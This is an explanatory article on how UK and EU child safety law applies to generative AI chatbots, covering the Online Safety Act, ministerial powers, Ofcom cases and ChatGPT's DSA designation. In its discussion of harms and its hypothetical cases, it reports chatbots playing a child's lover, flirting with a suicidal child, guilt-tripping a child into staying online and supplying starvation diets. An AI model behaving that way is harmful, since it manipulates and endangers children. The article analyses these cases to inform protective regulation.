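# Child safety regulation applied to generative AI services

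## What child safety law regulates, and what is different about generated output

Child safety regulation for generative AI services is the set of laws, codes and regulators' powers that protect people under 18 when they use software that composes text, images, audio or video in reply to them. Legislatures wrote most of these laws before such software existed, some for platforms that carry users' posts, such as social networks and video sites, and others for companies that collect personal data from children. Chatbots fit neither group of laws very well. The software itself composes what a child reads, rather than another user or an employee of the company. Regulators and courts have had to work out how far the older rules apply to chatbots, and since 2025 several legislatures have written new rules specifically for them.

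The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 illustrates the misfit. It is the country's main law on harmful material online, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it only lets people interact with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. These conditions correspond to older services, namely social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Mark Bunting, an Ofcom director, told MPs in April 2025 that the Act treats harmful AI-generated content "exactly the same way as any other type of content", but The Independent reported that he also said the Act covers chatbots only in some circumstances.

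### Kinds of service

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a conversational assistant offered for many uses, from homework to recipes. A companion chatbot sustains a social or emotional relationship with its user, usually through a character with a name, a face and some memory of earlier conversations. Novi, a companion service built on AI characters, reached nearly 6.5 million people a month worldwide in late 2025, and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

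Social networks also build assistants into their apps and list them alongside a child's friends. The best known is Snapchat's My AI. Neowin's *Children are forming emotional bonds with AI chatbots, report says*, which summarises a 2025 survey of UK children aged 9 to 17, puts My AI's use at 31%, close to Gemini (32%) and behind ChatGPT (43%).

An image generator makes pictures from a written description or alters a photograph the user supplies. An AI toy is a doll or soft animal with a microphone and speaker. It sends the child's speech to a model over the internet and plays the reply. The child is often too young to read a warning.

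In practice, how a child uses a chatbot determines what kind of service it is. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes an imagined pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to her. *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*, from The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works on youth suicide prevention, describes a survey of 13- to 24-year-olds in which 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those, 69% had used tools that were not designed for that purpose. A statute that covers only companion chatbots therefore has to settle whether ChatGPT counts as one when a child turns to it for emotional support, and statutes differ on this.

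### How a model composes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. It repeats this process hundreds of times until the reply is complete.

Suppose a child types "I hate how I look", and the model gives a 60% chance to opening its reply with "I'm", 25% to "That" and 15% to everything else. Two children who send the same words may get different openings, and the replies then diverge further because each token depends on the ones before it. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the child's wording will still change the result. Image generators work differently, but most start from random noise, so repeating a request normally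 produces a new picture.

Social networks and search engines handle content that already exists. A social network's moderators can review a post and delete it so that nobody sees it again, and its software can compare each new upload with a list of known illegal files. A search engine can remove a harmful page from its results. A chatbot writes its reply when the child sends a message, so nobody can review the reply beforehand, and deleting it afterwards does not affect the next one. Search is changing in the same way. Older tools sent people to a page, but AI tools now "generate the answers themselves", according to Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025).

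Developers can make harmful replies less likely by training the model to refuse certain requests, placing hidden instructions ahead of the conversation, and running a second program that checks each reply before it appears. None of these methods reduces the risk to zero, and the chance of seeing a harmful reply rises with the number of replies read. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a tester who reads 20 replies has a 98% chance of seeing no harmful ones, while a child who reads 100 has nearly a one in ten chance of seeing at least one.

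That sum holds only if the odds stay fixed, but they change over a long conversation because the model takes the earlier conversation as input for each reply. After two hours of romantic role-play, the most likely continuation is more romantic role-play, and the developer's instructions are a small part of the input. A reply that would almost never follow a first message can become quite likely by the two-hundredth. A conversation can also drift towards harm without any single reply being objectionable. *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper Ofcom published alongside its research of November 2026, considers risks of this sort. In Children of the Digital Age's account, the problem may be how an interaction develops over time, for instance when a child comes to rely on the chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends.

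### What lawmakers can regulate

Lawmakers have four things to work on: content, data, design and the product itself.

Content rules cover what a child may encounter on a service, such as pornography or encouragement to self-harm. Data rules cover what a company collects about a child, how long it keeps the data and who has to agree. The best-known is COPPA, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Design rules cover features, default settings and prompts to stay on the service. The UK government's 2026 consultation on children's lives online included such rules. *Summary of evidence document* (2026), from DSIT, the department responsible for technology, lists restrictions on "addictive design features" alongside possible age limits for AI chatbots. Product rules treat the service like anything else a company sells, and cover defects that injure people and deceptive claims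 by the seller.

A hypothetical example shows how these areas of regulation apply to different parts of a single conversation. A 13-year-old boy installs a companion app that is advertised on its store page as safe for teenagers. If the company never checked whether this is true, the claim is deceptive even before he starts using the app. When the sign-up screen asks for his year of birth, he enters 2004, and the app lets him in. Accepting any birth year a user enters is a design choice, and it also makes the company's data inaccurate, since its records now list him as an adult.

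A teenage boy asks an app for help with fractions, then mentions the name of his school and that his parents are separating. Few sign-up forms would ask for these details, but the app stores them all. Data law applies to that storage, but COPPA does not, because it protects only children under 13.

Suppose a child tells a character chatbot at ten o'clock that he has to go to bed. The chatbot replies that the character will be lonely without him, and a few minutes later he gets a notification on his phone. Both the reply and the notification are part of the service's design, but the reply is also text that the model generated. A content rule written as a list of forbidden subjects would not cover it.

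Suppose a boy asks a chatbot character how to get through three days without eating, and the reply sets out a schedule. Content rules apply to that reply if they cover the app at all. The UK's Online Safety Act puts the promotion of eating disorders in the same class as pornography. Later the boy writes that he would rather not wake up tomorrow, and the character keeps flirting. That reply promotes nothing, so content rules have little application. A design rule could have required a crisis protocol, a set procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If the boy comes to harm, his parents' lawyers will call the missing procedure a product defect.

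Content rules are the hardest to apply to generated output, because their usual remedy is taking an item down, and there is no posted item to remove. Product rules arguably become easier to apply, because a company whose own model wrote the reply has more difficulty than a social network in arguing that it only carried what somebody else wrote.

### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published on 24 November 2026, reports a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, carried out in August and September. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% only to ages 11 to 17, so the figure for the youngest children is uncertain. It gives 64% for adults and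 reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily. Of the child users, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 in the United States. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) dates the fieldwork to 29 April to 11 May 2026, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports the results. Of those surveyed, 65% had ever used AI in their free time, and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot".

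A slightly older Pew Research Center survey is the better US source on what teenagers use chatbots for. Of the 13- to 17-year-olds it surveyed in September and October 2025, 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Courthouse News reports that the sample was 1,458 and that 38% had created or edited images or videos.

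Some published figures for emotional use are far higher, mostly because they come from broader questions. The Jed Foundation surveyed 5,560 students at 21 US schools between October 2025 and April 2026, and 57% said they had turned to AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. A student who panics before an exam and asks ChatGPT for a revision plan could fairly say yes to that. When the question was about friendship or companionship, the figure fell to 12%, according to EconoTimes, which is close to what Ofcom and Pew found. Around one in ten is a reasonable estimate for children who use a chatbot as company, which is still a large number of children because chatbot use is so widespread.

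### The harms that regulators name

Five harms recur in what regulators and governments publish.

- Sexual content: a chatbot may describe sex to a child or play the part of a lover, as Meta's chatbots did in Wall Street Journal tests that Meta called manipulative, according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025).
- Self-harm: a chatbot may encourage a child who is thinking of suicide, supply a method, or carry on as though the child had said nothing.
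- Emotional dependence: the UK government has named the "emotionally dependent relationships" that young people may form with chatbots, as Diciu reported for the broadcaster LBC.
- Dangerous advice: a chatbot may give confident and wrong guidance on drugs, dieting or illness, and England's Children's Commissioner (2026) complains that adults are "far too relaxed" about distressed children who seek advice there and not from a trusted professional.
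- Abuse imagery: image generators can produce sexual pictures of children, including real ones whose photographs a classmate has copied.

### Do chatbots cause harm, or do troubled children use them more?

Researchers have good evidence of a link between emotional use of chatbots and poor mental health, but what the link means is much less clear. In preliminary findings that The Jed Foundation (2026) released in July, students who used AI for companionship, for problem-solving advice or in difficult moments were lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The researchers surveyed students only once, so the results cannot show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first, and Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that either is possible (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). The schools all belonged to the charity's own programmes,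 so the results do not represent the country.

Distress can be much more common among students who use a chatbot for comfort even if the chatbot does no harm. Suppose 20 of 100 students are in distress, and 60% of them use a chatbot for comfort, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on anybody. Then 12 of the 28 users (43%) would be in distress, compared with 8 of the 72 non-users (11%). In a survey, distress would be nearly four times as common among the users.

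Young people with less support do appear more likely to turn to generative AI. The Jed Foundation reports that 65% of young people who used it for their mental health said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. It also reports that those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to use it. In the UK, Internet Matters' *Me, Myself and AI* (2025) found that 16% of vulnerable children used chatbots because they wanted a friend.

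Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their mental health worse. To measure the second effect, researchers would need to follow the same children over time, or randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot less. The deaths that led families to sue can provide evidence of what a chatbot wrote in individual cases, but not of how often such cases occur or how many children chatbots have helped. Nobody can yet measure how much harm chatbots add to the distress that children bring to them.

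How much the unsettled evidence matters depends on the rule. A ban on sexual role-play with children, or on giving a child a method of suicide, needs no population study to support it. Time limits and outright bans for minors depend much more on that evidence. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes both, along with the "addiction" narrative. The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of bans and age checks, but Ambrose still says child suicides show "a clear need" for effective regulation and wants lawmakers to address conversations about suicide. The Children's Commissioner would not wait for better data. Bans are difficult to draft because a child with no one else to confide in may lose a bad source of comfort and get nothing in its place.

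## The UK Online Safety Act: which chatbots it covers and what it requires

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if the service that contains it is a user-to-user service, a search service or a publisher of pornography. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains how these three definitions apply to AI. Ofcom wrote it after an American teenager died following a relationship with a chatbot character, and after users of a chatbot platform made chatbots that imitated dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

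### The three definitions and the duties attached to them

A user-to-user service lets users encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. A chatbot app meets this test if people can share its replies with other users of the app, or if several people can talk to the chatbot in a group chat. It also meets the test if users can build their own characters and publish them for others to talk to. In that case Ofcom treats everything the character writes as user-generated content, even though a model composes it. AI output that somebody posts on a social network also counts as user-generated content, wherever they made it.

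Providers of user-to-user services have two sets of duties under Part 3 of the Act. The illegal content duties, in sections 9 and 10, require them to assess the risk that users will encounter criminal content, reduce that risk and take such content down. Providers must also assess in writing whether children are likely to use their service. If so, the children's safety duties require them to assess the risks to children and protect them from content that is legal but harmful. If a service allows the most harmful kinds of this content, such as pornography, the provider must keep children away from it by using highly effective age assurance, the Act's standard for age checks.

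*Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a summary of these duties by the law firm Katten, adds that a provider must update its illegal content assessment before making any significant change to the service. Replacing the model behind a chatbot is presumably such a change, and AI companies do that several times a year.

A search service lets a person search more than one website or database. A chatbot that uses live web results counts as a search service, for example when it draws on advice sites and patient forums to answer a health question. Search services have duties similar to those of social networks, but somewhat weaker. A social network must try to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content, while a search service must minimise the risk that they will.

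Part 5 of the Act covers services that publish pornography themselves, and Ofcom applies it to AI tools that can generate pornography. Providers must use highly effective age assurance so that children cannot normally reach the material. Part 5 applies to images, video and audio, so it does not cover a chatbot that only writes explicit stories. It also contains no general duty to deal with illegal content, which is why Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of xAI's chatbot Grok.

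In each case, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as Ofcom explained in January 2026. The percentage applies only to companies with revenue above £180 million, so a start-up with revenue of £5 million could in theory be fined more than three times its annual revenue. Actual fines have been much smaller. Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for running an AI "nudification" site without proper age checks, taking into account that the company had withdrawn the site from UK users.

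In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to drop a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom considers these powers too weak against companies abroad. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can seek such an order only while the breach continues. A site can therefore block UK visitors when Ofcom starts to investigate, leave its fine unpaid and reopen later. Griffiths describes collecting money from overseas sites with no UK assets as "particularly challenging". These limits matter especially for companion apps, because a small company can run one from anywhere.

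### Four invented services

The Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot that answers from its model alone without searching the web, does not let users share anything with each other, and cannot produce pornography. Suppose a company sells a revision app of this kind for teenagers. A 13-year-old girl asks it how to eat as little as possible before the summer, and it writes her a plan. The company has no duty under the Act to assess the risk of such a reply, and Ofcom cannot fine the company for it.

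The next version of the app can search the web, which makes it a search service, so the company now has to assess risks to children and act on them. But Ofcom (2026) explained in a statement on 3 February that Part 3 of the Act covers AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. The duties therefore apply to the girl's diet plan if the app builds it from what it finds online, but not if the model writes it from what it learned in training. The girl may not be able to tell which happened, and the wording of the two plans could be identical.

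On a character platform, users write and publish descriptions of characters. Suppose one user creates a jealous boyfriend, and a 14-year-old girl talks to it every night. The platform is a user-to-user service, and on Ofcom's reading the character's replies are user-generated content even in a private chat, because another user created the character. If the company's staff had written the same character, its private replies would apparently fall outside Part 3, unless the chatbot searched the web or the girl shared them. It seems odd for a child's protection to depend on who wrote the character's description. A platform could also dispute Ofcom's reading by arguing that the company's model wrote thousands of replies from a user's description that may have been only three lines long.

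The last service is an erotic companion app with no search function and no contact between users. It sends pictures and voice messages as well as text, so Part 5 applies and the company must check ages. If the company removed the pictures and voice messages, leaving only written sexual role-play, the Act would no longer require an age check. Even when Part 5 applies, it requires the company to keep children out but not to consider what the character says to a user who mentions suicide.

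*Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), the government's July 2026 response to its consultation on children's lives online, states that most of the chatbots children use are already within the Act's scope. This is plausible, since the popular general-purpose chatbots search the web. The document adds that the Act requires these services to act on illegal content and on content harmful to children, but it does not mention that many of their replies fall outside those duties. A child who confides in a general-purpose chatbot will often get a reply that involves no search, so the gap in the Act's coverage is larger than a count of services would suggest.

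### The Novi case

On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened its first investigation of a companion chatbot, Novi Ltd's Joi.com. The case concerned pornography rather than emotional harm. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) gives two grounds. Novi may have failed to use highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornographic content, as section 12 requires, and may have failed to carry out and record an assessment of whether children were likely to use the service, as section 36 requires.

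Both sections belong to Part 3, so Ofcom was evidently treating Joi.com as a user-to-user service and not just as a publisher of pornography. By contrast, Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* relied on section 81, the age-check duty in Part 5. Ofcom had begun its age-check programme with Part 5 services in January 2025, and extended it that July to services that allow user-generated pornography. If Ofcom wins the Joi.com case under Part 3, it will have established that a companion service can owe the full children's safety duties, which also cover content about suicide and self-harm, whereas a Part 5 case could only have led to an age check.

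Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider Novi's response before it can fine the company. Ofcom still listed the case as open in June 2026, and no outcome is known.

### Section 216A: a power over illegal content

Two Acts that became law on 29 April 2026 let ministers extend these rules without a further Act. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act, which allows the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. The amendments must aim to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, and from people using AI services to commit the serious crimes that the Act lists as priority offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service, so the revision app would qualify.

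Ministers could use the power to place the illegal content duties on AI services and give Ofcom the same powers to investigate and fine. Some existing duties cover only priority illegal content, but the regulations may extend them to all illegal content that an AI service generates. The regulations may also require providers to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and cover companies abroad whose services have links with the UK. Ministers can also exempt whole classes of AI service.

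The children's safety duties are missing from this list. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide may well be producing illegal content, because encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, but recommending a starvation diet is usually legal. Ministers could therefore use section 216A to make the revision app address encouragement of suicide but probably not starvation diets, even though the Online Safety Act already treats eating disorder content as among the most harmful to children.

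Section 216A places no duty on any provider until ministers make regulations. Section 249 requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations before then. The law firm Winston Taylor predicted in *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) that the new duties were unlikely before 2027.

### Is it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot?

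In March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 for an amendment that would also have created a criminal offence, de Wolfe reported for LBC. The amendment came from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record, it would have made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available an AI chatbot" that produces content promoting terrorism or threatening national security, or one whose maker had not assessed that risk.

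For users under 18, the amendments extended the offence to pornography and to content that encourages suicide, self-injury, eating disorders, serious violence or bullying, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

Law firms' accounts differ on whether the Act creates the chatbot offence. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* states that it does. On 11 June 2026, RPC described the offence as a proposal still on its way to the House of Commons, although the bill had become law six weeks earlier. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists the Act's new offences, including those on AI image generators, but does not mention one for chatbots, and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

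Osborne Clarke is right that the offence did not survive. After the Commons disagreed with Kidron's amendments, she asked the Lords on 16 April to insist on them and lost by 115 votes to 121 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The Act instead contains the power in section 248 and the progress report in section 249, which the government had offered in place of her amendments. Wiggin describes a clause on companies' liability for crimes by senior managers as "nestled between" the two chatbot measures, but in the Act that clause is section 250, after both AI sections, so Wiggin may have been working from an earlier version of the bill.

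Kidron told the Lords that she had met with "process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament. The minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the two sides shared an aim but disagreed about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. Kidron also objected that the government's regulations would not extend to enforcement or redress. She was only partly right. Section 216A lets ministers give Ofcom its full enforcement powers over AI services, including fines, and lets them require providers to handle complaints, but it does not give parents a right to sue.

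Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendments, described them in the same debate as creating "strict offences" for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material (Parallel Parliament). No developer can rule out harmful replies entirely, so a chatbot that writes millions of replies a day would almost certainly produce something on the list eventually, and its maker could then be prosecuted however careful it had been. The part of the proposal that punished companies for failing to assess or reduce known risks was easier to defend, because a careful company could comply with it.

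### Section 214A: a power over children's access

Section 70 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* inserts section 214A into the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers require the provider of a "specified" internet service to block children up to a chosen age from the service or from particular features. Ministers can also limit how long children use a service each day, and at what hours. They can specify any internet service, including a chatbot that has no search function and doesn't let users share content. Ofcom can enforce the rules with the same fines as the rest of the Online Safety Act.

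Section 214A is a poor substitute for the children's safety duties, though. Ministers could use it to close the revision app to anyone under 16, or to switch off one of its features. It is much less clear that they could make the company assess and reduce the risk of harmful dieting advice while leaving the app open to children. A minister might try to impose the children's safety duties through regulations, which can apply other provisions of the Online Safety Act, but the power's stated purpose is to prevent or restrict access.

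The Act also obliges the Secretary of State to use this power to make whatever provision he or she considers appropriate following the consultation on growing up online, which ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and drew more than 116,000 responses. In the first of two stages of its response, on 15 June, the government announced a ban on social media companies serving under-16s and two measures on chatbots. Chatbot services that primarily offer sexualised content would have to keep out everyone under 18. Other chatbots would not be allowed to offer children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play.

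These measures would cover erotic companion apps that send only text, which Part 5 does not. They would also apply to a general-purpose chatbot that plays a child's lover when asked, even if its maker never advertised it for that purpose. Cases between these and harmless uses will be difficult, such as a romance story a 16-year-old writes with a chatbot's help. The government has left the detailed definitions to the regulations.

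DSIT's July response added mandatory breaks for users under 18, because long conversations with chatbots may foster emotional dependence. Chatbots will have to interrupt these users at intervals, and experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner, will advise ministers on how often and for how long. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt. In the consultation, 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, and 80% of those who answered the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not represent the public.

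They also do not show that breaks work. The government ran four-week pilots with around 300 teenagers, but these tested time limits, curfews and removal for social media apps, not chatbots. A break might help a child who has lost track of time, but it might also cut off a distressed child in the middle of a conversation about self-harm. The July response does not explain what the chatbot should do in that case.

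The government was vaguer about mental health advice. It promised stronger action on chatbots that give children harmful, inaccurate or unverified advice, and said it would consider banning children from certain services if other safeguards were not enough. It also noted that the medicines regulator, the MHRA, can already act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose or treat a mental health condition. A companion chatbot that comforts a depressed teenager without making such a claim would seem to be outside the MHRA's remit.

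All of this was the policy of Keir Starmer's government. It is unclear which chatbot measures the next government has kept, or whether it has laid any regulations on them before Parliament. The new ministers still have a duty to act after the consultation, but they decide what action is appropriate.

The statutory timetable does little to ensure that chatbots are regulated. Ministers had three months from Royal Assent to publish a progress statement, and then have twelve months to lay the first regulations under section 214A. The Starmer government planned to use that first set, due by the end of 2026, for the social media ban. Laying it would meet the deadline even if it did not cover chatbots. For chatbots, the government promised only, in its July response, to make further regulations within a year.

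### Ministerial powers or a new Act?

Chatbot companies know that more rules are likely but not what the rules will be. In May 2026, Winston Taylor warned its clients of "a high degree of uncertainty" because the Act did not specify which services the access rules would cover or at what ages. The June and July announcements settled part of this for chatbots, but they did not define when a service is "primarily" sexual or specify how long a break must last. A small company may reasonably hesitate to pay for an age-check system that the regulations could make unnecessary or inadequate.

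Another objection is constitutional. Iptegrity's *UK to have children's social media ban by summer 2027* calls the powers in section 214A "sweeping" and notes that "internet services" is a broader term than the Online Safety Act's own "user-to-user services". Both Houses must approve regulations under either section, but in practice they can only accept or reject them as a whole, so they cannot amend a bad definition of a companion chatbot as they could in a bill.

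The usual argument against defining chatbots in an Act of Parliament is that Acts take too long. Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* makes this point in its title, and the history of the Online Safety Act supports it. The Act passed in 2023, but providers had until March 2025 to complete their first assessments of illegal content, and companion chatbots gained millions of users in the meantime. If Parliament wrote a detailed definition of a chatbot into an Act now, the definition could be out of date before Ofcom finished its guidance.

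Speed is a weaker argument for taking a power than it first appears. In spring 2026, Parliament was already considering a suitable bill, and the Lords had added rules on chatbots to it. Ministers could have rewritten Kidron's amendments as a duty to assess and reduce risks, and put that duty in the Act. Because they took a power instead, the new duties will arrive later.

The objection about uncertainty applies much more to section 214A than to section 216A. To prepare for section 216A, a chatbot company can read sections 9 and 10 today and begin assessing how its product might produce illegal content, because ministers have said they want to extend duties of that kind. It has no comparable model for section 214A, under which the rules could range from a short daily break to a complete ban for under-18s. Parliament could have reduced that uncertainty by setting out in the Act which kinds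 of chatbot ministers may bar children from using, and on what evidence, while leaving technical details such as the length of breaks to regulations.

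## The EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

The EU's online safety law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, because it can search the web. The UK's online safety law covers it for the same reason. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, a 2022 law on services that carry or organise other people's content. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems whether or not they carry anyone's content, but few of its rules concern children.

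### The DSA's ladder of services

The DSA adds duties in tiers, based on what a service does with information its users supply. Intermediary services, the broadest class, transmit or store this information, and include broadband providers. Hosting services, such as cloud storage, store it at the user's request and must let people report illegal content. Online platforms, such as social networks and app stores, are hosting services that also make the stored information available to the public. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them.

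A standalone chatbot does not fit neatly into any of these classes. It may be a hosting service for the messages it stores from a child, but the company's own model writes the replies. The replies are not public. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces the DSA's definition of dissemination as making information available "to a potentially unlimited number of third parties", and a private chat has no third parties.

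A service on which users publish their own characters looks more like an online platform, because users write the character descriptions and anyone can open them. Even on such a service, the model writes each reply for one person. Ofcom treats these replies as user-generated content, but the DSA's definitions do not clearly support classifying them that way.

### Is a chatbot with web search a search engine?

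The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" using a keyword, voice request, phrase or "other input", and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT arguably meets this definition when a child asks whether tomorrow's train strike is still on and it replies with a paragraph containing links.

One objection to treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that an intermediary connects users to other people's content, whereas a chatbot that reads five pages and writes its own summary is closer to an author. But Google also puts AI-written summaries above its links and is still a search engine. A stronger objection is that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* described it as not a search platform "in the strict sense of the term".

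After OpenAI reported user numbers above the threshold in October 2025, a Commission spokesman told reporters that language models had to be assessed on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. Agence Europe reported that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, but the decision came five months after that. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer users' queries by searching the web, among other things. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision.

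OpenAI publishes user figures only for ChatGPT's search function, averaged over six months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 11.2 million users in October 2024 and 41.3 million, just short of the threshold, in the six months to March 2025. The figure reached 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

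This route does not cover most companion apps. Novi has nearly 6.5 million users worldwide, so it would be far below the threshold even if it added web search and all its users lived in the EU.

### What designation requires for children

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Article 34 requires it to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including harm to children's rights, the protection of minors and users' mental well-being. It must do so every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. For children, these can include age verification, parental controls and tools that help a child report abuse or get support, according to the second annual report on systemic risks by the European Board for Digital Services (2026),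 the body of national regulators that advises the Commission.

If a 15-year-old girl asks ChatGPT every night for a month why her friends have stopped speaking to her, and the chatbot never searches the web, the children's safety duties in the UK's Online Safety Act would not cover its replies. The DSA could produce a different result because Article 34 is not tied to individual items of content. It covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a service and its related systems, and from how people use the service (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022).

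How far the DSA covers ChatGPT depends on what the designated service is. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" but consider the question open. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. OpenAI could similarly argue that only ChatGPT's search function is covered.

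The broader reading, which includes replies written without a search, is more convincing. Snapchat's users can tell a public post from a private message, but ChatGPT's users type everything into the same box, and the software often determines automatically whether to search. A risk assessment limited to replies that used a search would omit much of what a lonely teenager uses the service for. The Commission has not committed itself to either reading, but it mentions powers to examine the functions behind the service and "where applicable, any related system".

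OpenAI writes the first assessment itself, and independent auditors then check its compliance. OpenAI must publish the reports, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its annual turnover for breaches, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. These data could help show whether chatbots make distressed children worse, which surveys cannot establish, but children's conversations are extremely sensitive and researchers may get access to few of them.

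### Article 28 and chatbots built into platforms

Article 28 of the DSA is the main provision on children for platforms below the 45 million threshold. It requires online platforms that children can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". The duty still applies to a platform whose terms ban children if it does nothing effective to keep them out. Article 19 exempts companies that have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

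The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 28 on 14 July 2025. Their preface to the subject of AI is brief: the growing integration of chatbots and companions into platforms may worsen existing risks to minors and create new ones. European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) then sets out what a platform should do with such features:

- assess the risks to minors before offering them an AI feature, and review those risks again when it adds generative AI tools;
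- leave the feature off until the child turns it on, make it easy to turn off, and let children and their guardians opt out;
- warn the child, in simple language and throughout the conversation, that the chatbot is not a person and can be wrong;
- use filters to stop the AI producing harmful content, and keep the chatbot from steering children towards purchases.

The European Commission advises platforms not to suggest a chatbot to a child as a contact or list it alongside the child's friends. This describes Snapchat's My AI almost exactly, though the Commission does not name it. Because the recommendation concerns design, a regulator can check it by opening the app on a test account, without reading any replies. The recommendation to prevent harmful content is much harder to check because the chatbot's output varies each time.

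*Final DSA guidelines deliver historic win for children's rights online*, by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, credits the group's own lobbying with making the AI safeguards stronger in the final guidelines than in the draft. The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission has said it will use them as a benchmark, but a platform that follows them all could still breach Article 28, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

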